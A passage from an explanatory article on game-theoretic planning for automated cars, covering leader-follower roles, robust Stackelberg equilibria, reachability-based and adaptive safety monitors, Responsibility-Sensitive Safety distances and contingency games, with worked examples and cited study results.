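| No leader, one car ahead or faster | One passes first | One passes first |
| One leader, one follower, equal starts | Leader goes, follower yields | Leader goes, follower yields |
| Two leaders | Reported as one car yielding | Crash |
| Two followers | Not tested | Both stop |

The experiment tested wrongly assigned roles, and the physical cars behaved as the two-car game predicts. They crashed when both were leaders and stood still when both were followers.

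In Kataria and colleagues' experiment, the conflict between two leaders is probably enough to explain the physical crash without any sensor noise. They attribute the crash to noisy estimates of position and speed, and conclude that the simulation resolved the same conflict safely. But the centres of the simulated cars came within 2.3 centimetres of each other, and a one-tenth-scale car is roughly 40 centimetres long, so unless the figure is a misprint, those cars overlapped too. The measured car also averaged 0.375 metres per second, exactly as it did when the other car was a follower.

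A leader in this design can still yield. It did so when the other car crossed at a constant speed and ignored it, because the predicted penalty for a collision was too high. When two leaders start from rest with neither ahead, the predicted penalty doesn't get that high early on, because each can keep expecting the other to wait.

The longest calculation on the physical cars took 0.76 milliseconds, well within the 10 milliseconds available. The Stackelberg controller averaged about 0.27 to 0.29 milliseconds and the Nash controller about 0.04, so assigning a leader didn't save computing time here. Conflicting roles can lead to a crash, as they did in this experiment, but Kataria and colleagues don't state how many physical runs they made of each case, so we can't estimate how often this would happen.

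### Followers who are almost rational

A leader can also do badly when both sides agree on who leads. Suppose the driver of the heavy truck from the first section now prefers waiting to crashing, but only by 0.1. If the car driver commits to Go, the truck driver's best response is to yield, and the car driver gets 1. If the truck driver goes by mistake, their own payoff is only 0.1 lower, but the car driver gets −10.

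Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, plan for errors of this kind. They let the follower choose any reply that costs it less than some amount δ compared with its best one:

$$B_\delta(x) = \{\, y : u_F(x,y) > \max_{y'} u_F(x,y') - \delta \,\}$$

The leader then assumes that the follower will choose whichever of these replies is worst for the leader:

$$\max_x \; \min_{y \in B_\delta(x)} u_L(x,y)$$

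In the truck game, a leader that allows for errors of 0.2 yields and accepts 0. In other games the protection costs much less. In the version of Conitzer's game with an extra point for the leader, a leader that plays Up 49% of the time expects 3.49. But if the follower wrongly picks Left, which costs the follower only 0.02, the leader gets 1.49. That is less than the 2 it would get without committing at all. A robust leader shifts further towards Down:

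| Error allowed for (δ) | Chance of Up | Leader's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49% | 3.49 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 3.40 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 3.20 |
| 1 | 0% | 3.00 |
| More than 1 | 100% | 2.00 |

The guarantee falls gradually until δ reaches 1, where it drops suddenly because no plan can make Right better than Left by enough to rule out an error.

Gan and colleagues call the largest such margin the inducibility gap, Δ. It is the biggest number for which the leader can make each of the follower's options better than all the others by at least Δ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, a robust leader gets at least

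$$u_{\text{strong}} - \frac{\delta}{\Delta}$$

where $u_{\text{strong}}$ is its payoff in the ordinary strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof mixes the ordinary plan with a little of the plan that makes the desired reply most attractive, which pushes every other reply out of the follower's reach.

The guarantee holds whatever causes the error, whether the leader has the follower's payoffs slightly wrong or the follower misreads the plan or miscalculates. But finding a robust plan, or even a close approximation, is NP-hard in general, though it is manageable when the follower has few options. Simpler plans are not always adequate substitutes. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both the ordinary Stackelberg plan and the maximin plan fall short of the robust one by at least a quarter of the payoff scale.

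The main danger on the road, however, is large errors. A driver who goes when Car 1 is already going loses 10 in the two-car game, so no small δ covers a distracted or stubborn driver who does this. If Car 1 allowed for errors of more than 10, it could guarantee itself only its maximin payoff of −5/6.

With several followers, the leader can't be sure how they will respond even if nobody makes an error, because the followers may have more than one equilibrium among themselves. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) assumes they play the equilibrium that is worst for the leader. A single indifferent follower might choose the action the leader prefers, but a group has less reason to settle on the equilibrium the leader prefers, since another one may be better for all of them.

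### Preparing for anything the other driver could do

A stricter approach relies only on assumptions about what the other vehicle can physically do, not about what its driver wants. Suppose Car 1 needs three seconds to cross a road, and Car 2 is approaching at 15 metres per second. Car 1 needs a gap of 36 metres on the assumption that Car 2 will brake at 2 metres per second squared, and 45 metres on the assumption that it will hold its speed. If Car 2 might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, Car 1 needs 58.5 metres.

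Backward reachability analysis applies this reasoning to both cars' speed and steering. Let $\ell(x)$ measure how far the cars are from colliding when their positions and speeds are $x$, with zero or less meaning a collision. Let $u_R$ be the automated car's controls and $u_H$ the human driver's, which both can change at every instant. The worst outcome over the next $T$ seconds is

$$V(x) = \max_{u_R} \; \min_{u_H} \; \min_{0 \le t \le T} \ell\big(x(t)\big)$$

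The unsafe set contains every state with $V(x) \le 0$, where the human driver could force a collision whatever the car does. A safety monitor leaves the planner unrestricted until the car reaches the edge of this set, then takes over with the control that achieves the maximum.

Outside the unsafe set, the car can avoid a collision for the next $T$ seconds whatever the other driver does. This guarantee requires accurate sensing of both vehicles, a correct model of how they move and correct limits on what the human driver can do with the controls. It doesn't require correct assumptions about who leads, payoffs or intentions.

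A worst-case monitor intervenes frequently. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) simulated a car merging into a roundabout near a driver who would have made room. The monitor still took over in 23.3% of time steps, and in one illustrated case it made the car abandon the merge.

### Trusting the model only while it fits

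To reduce these interventions, Tian and colleagues use a leader-follower model to rule out very unlikely behaviour, but withdraw that trust when the driver stops fitting the model. If the human driver is a follower, the model gives each of their possible courses the probability

$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R; \beta) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x, u_H, u_R)}$$

where $R_H$ is the driver's reward. If the driver is a leader, the model replaces $u_R$ with the car's best response to $u_H$. The number β measures how closely the driver follows the model. At β = 0 every course is equally likely, and at high β the driver almost always picks the best one.

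The car keeps a probability for each combination of role and β, and updates it by Bayes' rule as it observes the other driver. It discards courses with a probability below 0.001 and computes the unsafe set against the remaining range of controls. If the driver behaves strangely, the probability of a low β rises, which brings the discarded courses back and enlarges the unsafe set.

In the two-car game, suppose Car 1 goes and Car 2 is a follower. With β = 1, the probability that Car 2 also goes is about 0.005%, so Car 1 can ignore that possibility. With β = 0.1, the probability is 27%. If Car 1 is uncertain about β, it can ignore the possibility only if it thinks the chance that β = 0.1 is below about 0.4%.

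The table gives the share of time steps in which each monitor took over. Each figure is an average over 20 simulated encounters:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout: worst case | Roundabout: adaptive | Highway: worst case | Highway: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the leader-follower game | 23.3% | 4.7% | 28.3% | 9.2% |
| Plays it with errors | 29.8% | 7.3% | 43.2% | 17.4% |
| Ignores the car | 42.1% | 41.7% | 64.8% | 62.3% |

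Neither monitor allowed a collision. When Tian and colleagues removed the check on β, so that the monitor always trusted the leader-follower model, the car collided with the driver who ignored it in 25% of encounters. When they kept the check but replaced the model with one in which people don't react to the car, there were no collisions, but the monitor took over almost as often as the worst-case one. The leader-follower model therefore made the car less cautious, and the check prevented collisions when a driver didn't behave as the model predicted.

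The adaptive monitor's guarantee is weaker than the worst-case one because it holds only if the driver stays within the range the car still allows for. A driver who follows the model for several seconds and then does something unexpected may leave the car too little time to react. The evidence is also limited, since 40 encounters without a collision with the driver who ignores the car are still consistent with a true collision rate as high as 7%.

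Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 encounters from real traffic. The adaptive monitor flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did, but real drivers still crossed its limits. They even crossed the limits of a monitor that was given the range of controls the other driver was about to use. These methods therefore count some ordinary driving as unsafe.

### Distances that follow from duties

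Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a compromise between trusting a prediction and preparing for everything. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which sells driving technology. It starts from the legal duty of care, under which drivers may assume that others will behave reasonably, and defines reasonable behavior numerically.

For a car at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$, the safe distance is

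$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during its response time ρ and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The formula assumes that the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, $a_{\text{acc}}$ = 2, $b_{\min}$ = 4 and $b_{\max}$ = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car then needs a gap of 38 metres. An automated car that responds in half a second needs 26 metres.

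If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must brake according to the formula. When the gap first reaches the limit, the car still has just enough room to stop, so a car that always responds in time never hits the one in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement and prove that no collisions occur on a road with parallel lanes if everyone complies. A car can also check each neighbour separately and follow the strictest limit, which keeps the computation small.

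Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is a set of conditions that any planner can meet, more than a method of driving, and that safety follows from those conditions as a theorem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm the result for cars moving forwards and backwards along a road. Such a proof removes doubt about the reasoning, but the numbers that go into it can still be wrong.

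If engineers set $b_{\max}$ to 6 in the example above, the safe distance shrinks to 33 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8, that distance is almost 5 metres too short to prevent a crash in the worst case. If engineers instead assume that the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance grows to 52 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. They want regulators to choose values such as $b_{\max}$.

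RSS follows the rule that "right-of-way is given, not taken", so even a car with priority must not insist on it if the other driver fails to give way. A Stackelberg leader takes the right-of-way when it moves first to make the other driver yield. In Mountain View, following the rule would have meant waiting for the bus to slow down before pulling into its path.

RSS still relies on other drivers, but it requires less of them than a best response. A car may join a main road if the approaching driver can stop in time by reacting and braking normally. If that driver is looking at a phone, a crash can still happen, though it would be that driver's responsibility. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this because a car surrounded by others cannot rule out a collision. They guarantee only that the automated car won't *cause* an accident, assuming its sensors and software work correctly.

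### Keeping a way out

A car can sometimes avoid choosing between trust and caution by waiting for more information while it keeps moving. In contingency planning, it makes one plan for each intention the other driver might have, and all the plans begin with the same movements. They separate at the branching time, when the other driver's intention is expected to be clear.

Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, build this into a game. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability of intention θ, $J$ the car's cost, and $z^R_\theta$ and $z^H_\theta$ the paths of the car and the human under that intention. The car solves

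$$\min \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, J(z^R_\theta, z^H_\theta)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad h_\theta(z^R_\theta, z^H_\theta) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } \theta, \qquad u^R_{\theta,t} = u^R_{\theta',t} \ \text{ for } t < t_b$$

The condition on $h_\theta$ rules out collisions under every intention, however unlikely. The other condition makes the car's controls the same for every intention before the branching time $t_b$. For each θ, the human responds with the path that is best for someone with that intention.

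A simple case shows what the branching time does. Car 1 approaches the gap at 10 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 12.5 metres to stop. If Car 2's intention will be clear in $t_b$ seconds, Car 1 can keep its speed for now as long as its distance from the gap is at least

$$10\,t_b + 12.5$$

With a branching time of 1.5 seconds, this distance is 27.5 metres. If Car 1 expects Car 2's intention to become clear after only one second, it will keep its speed when it is 22.5 metres from the gap. If the intention actually takes 1.5 seconds to become clear, Car 1 will have 7.5 metres left and be unable to stop before the gap. If Car 1 instead assumes three seconds, it has to start slowing at 42.5 metres, which is often unnecessary.

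Peters and colleagues tested contingency games in simulations of a pedestrian crossing the road and a car overtaking on a highway, with 70 starting positions for each road user whose intention was uncertain. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the rest. Contingency-game planners and planners that assumed they would never learn the other's intention both failed in less than 1% of cases, but the contingency-game planners drove more efficiently.

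These results depend on the person's real intention being on the car's list of possible intentions. The simulated people acted out one of the intentions the car was considering, and the car's own game model generated their movements. The tests therefore didn't include a pedestrian who stops to pick something up, or a driver who goes straight on from a turning lane when the car has considered only a turn. The car is guaranteed a safe continuation for every intention on its list, provided the real one becomes clear in time.

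Estimating the branching time is difficult for the same reason. *RACP* (2024) notes that earlier reachability-based methods consider the other drivers' worst behaviour, which puts the branching time as late as possible and makes the car cautious. *RACP* instead includes a measure of risk in the plan to balance safety against delay. Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time by simulating how quickly the car's beliefs would settle under each intention. Their method performed better than assuming that all uncertainty would be resolved one step later, but worse than a version given the true branching time.

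Several road users may also reveal their intentions at different times. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) points out that if a plan has a single branching time for everyone, a car may act on one driver's clear signal while still guessing about another. If it waits for the slowest signal, it wastes what it has already learned. The paper proposes using several branching times. More branches require more computation, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, finds that such games are still demanding to solve in real time in dense traffic.
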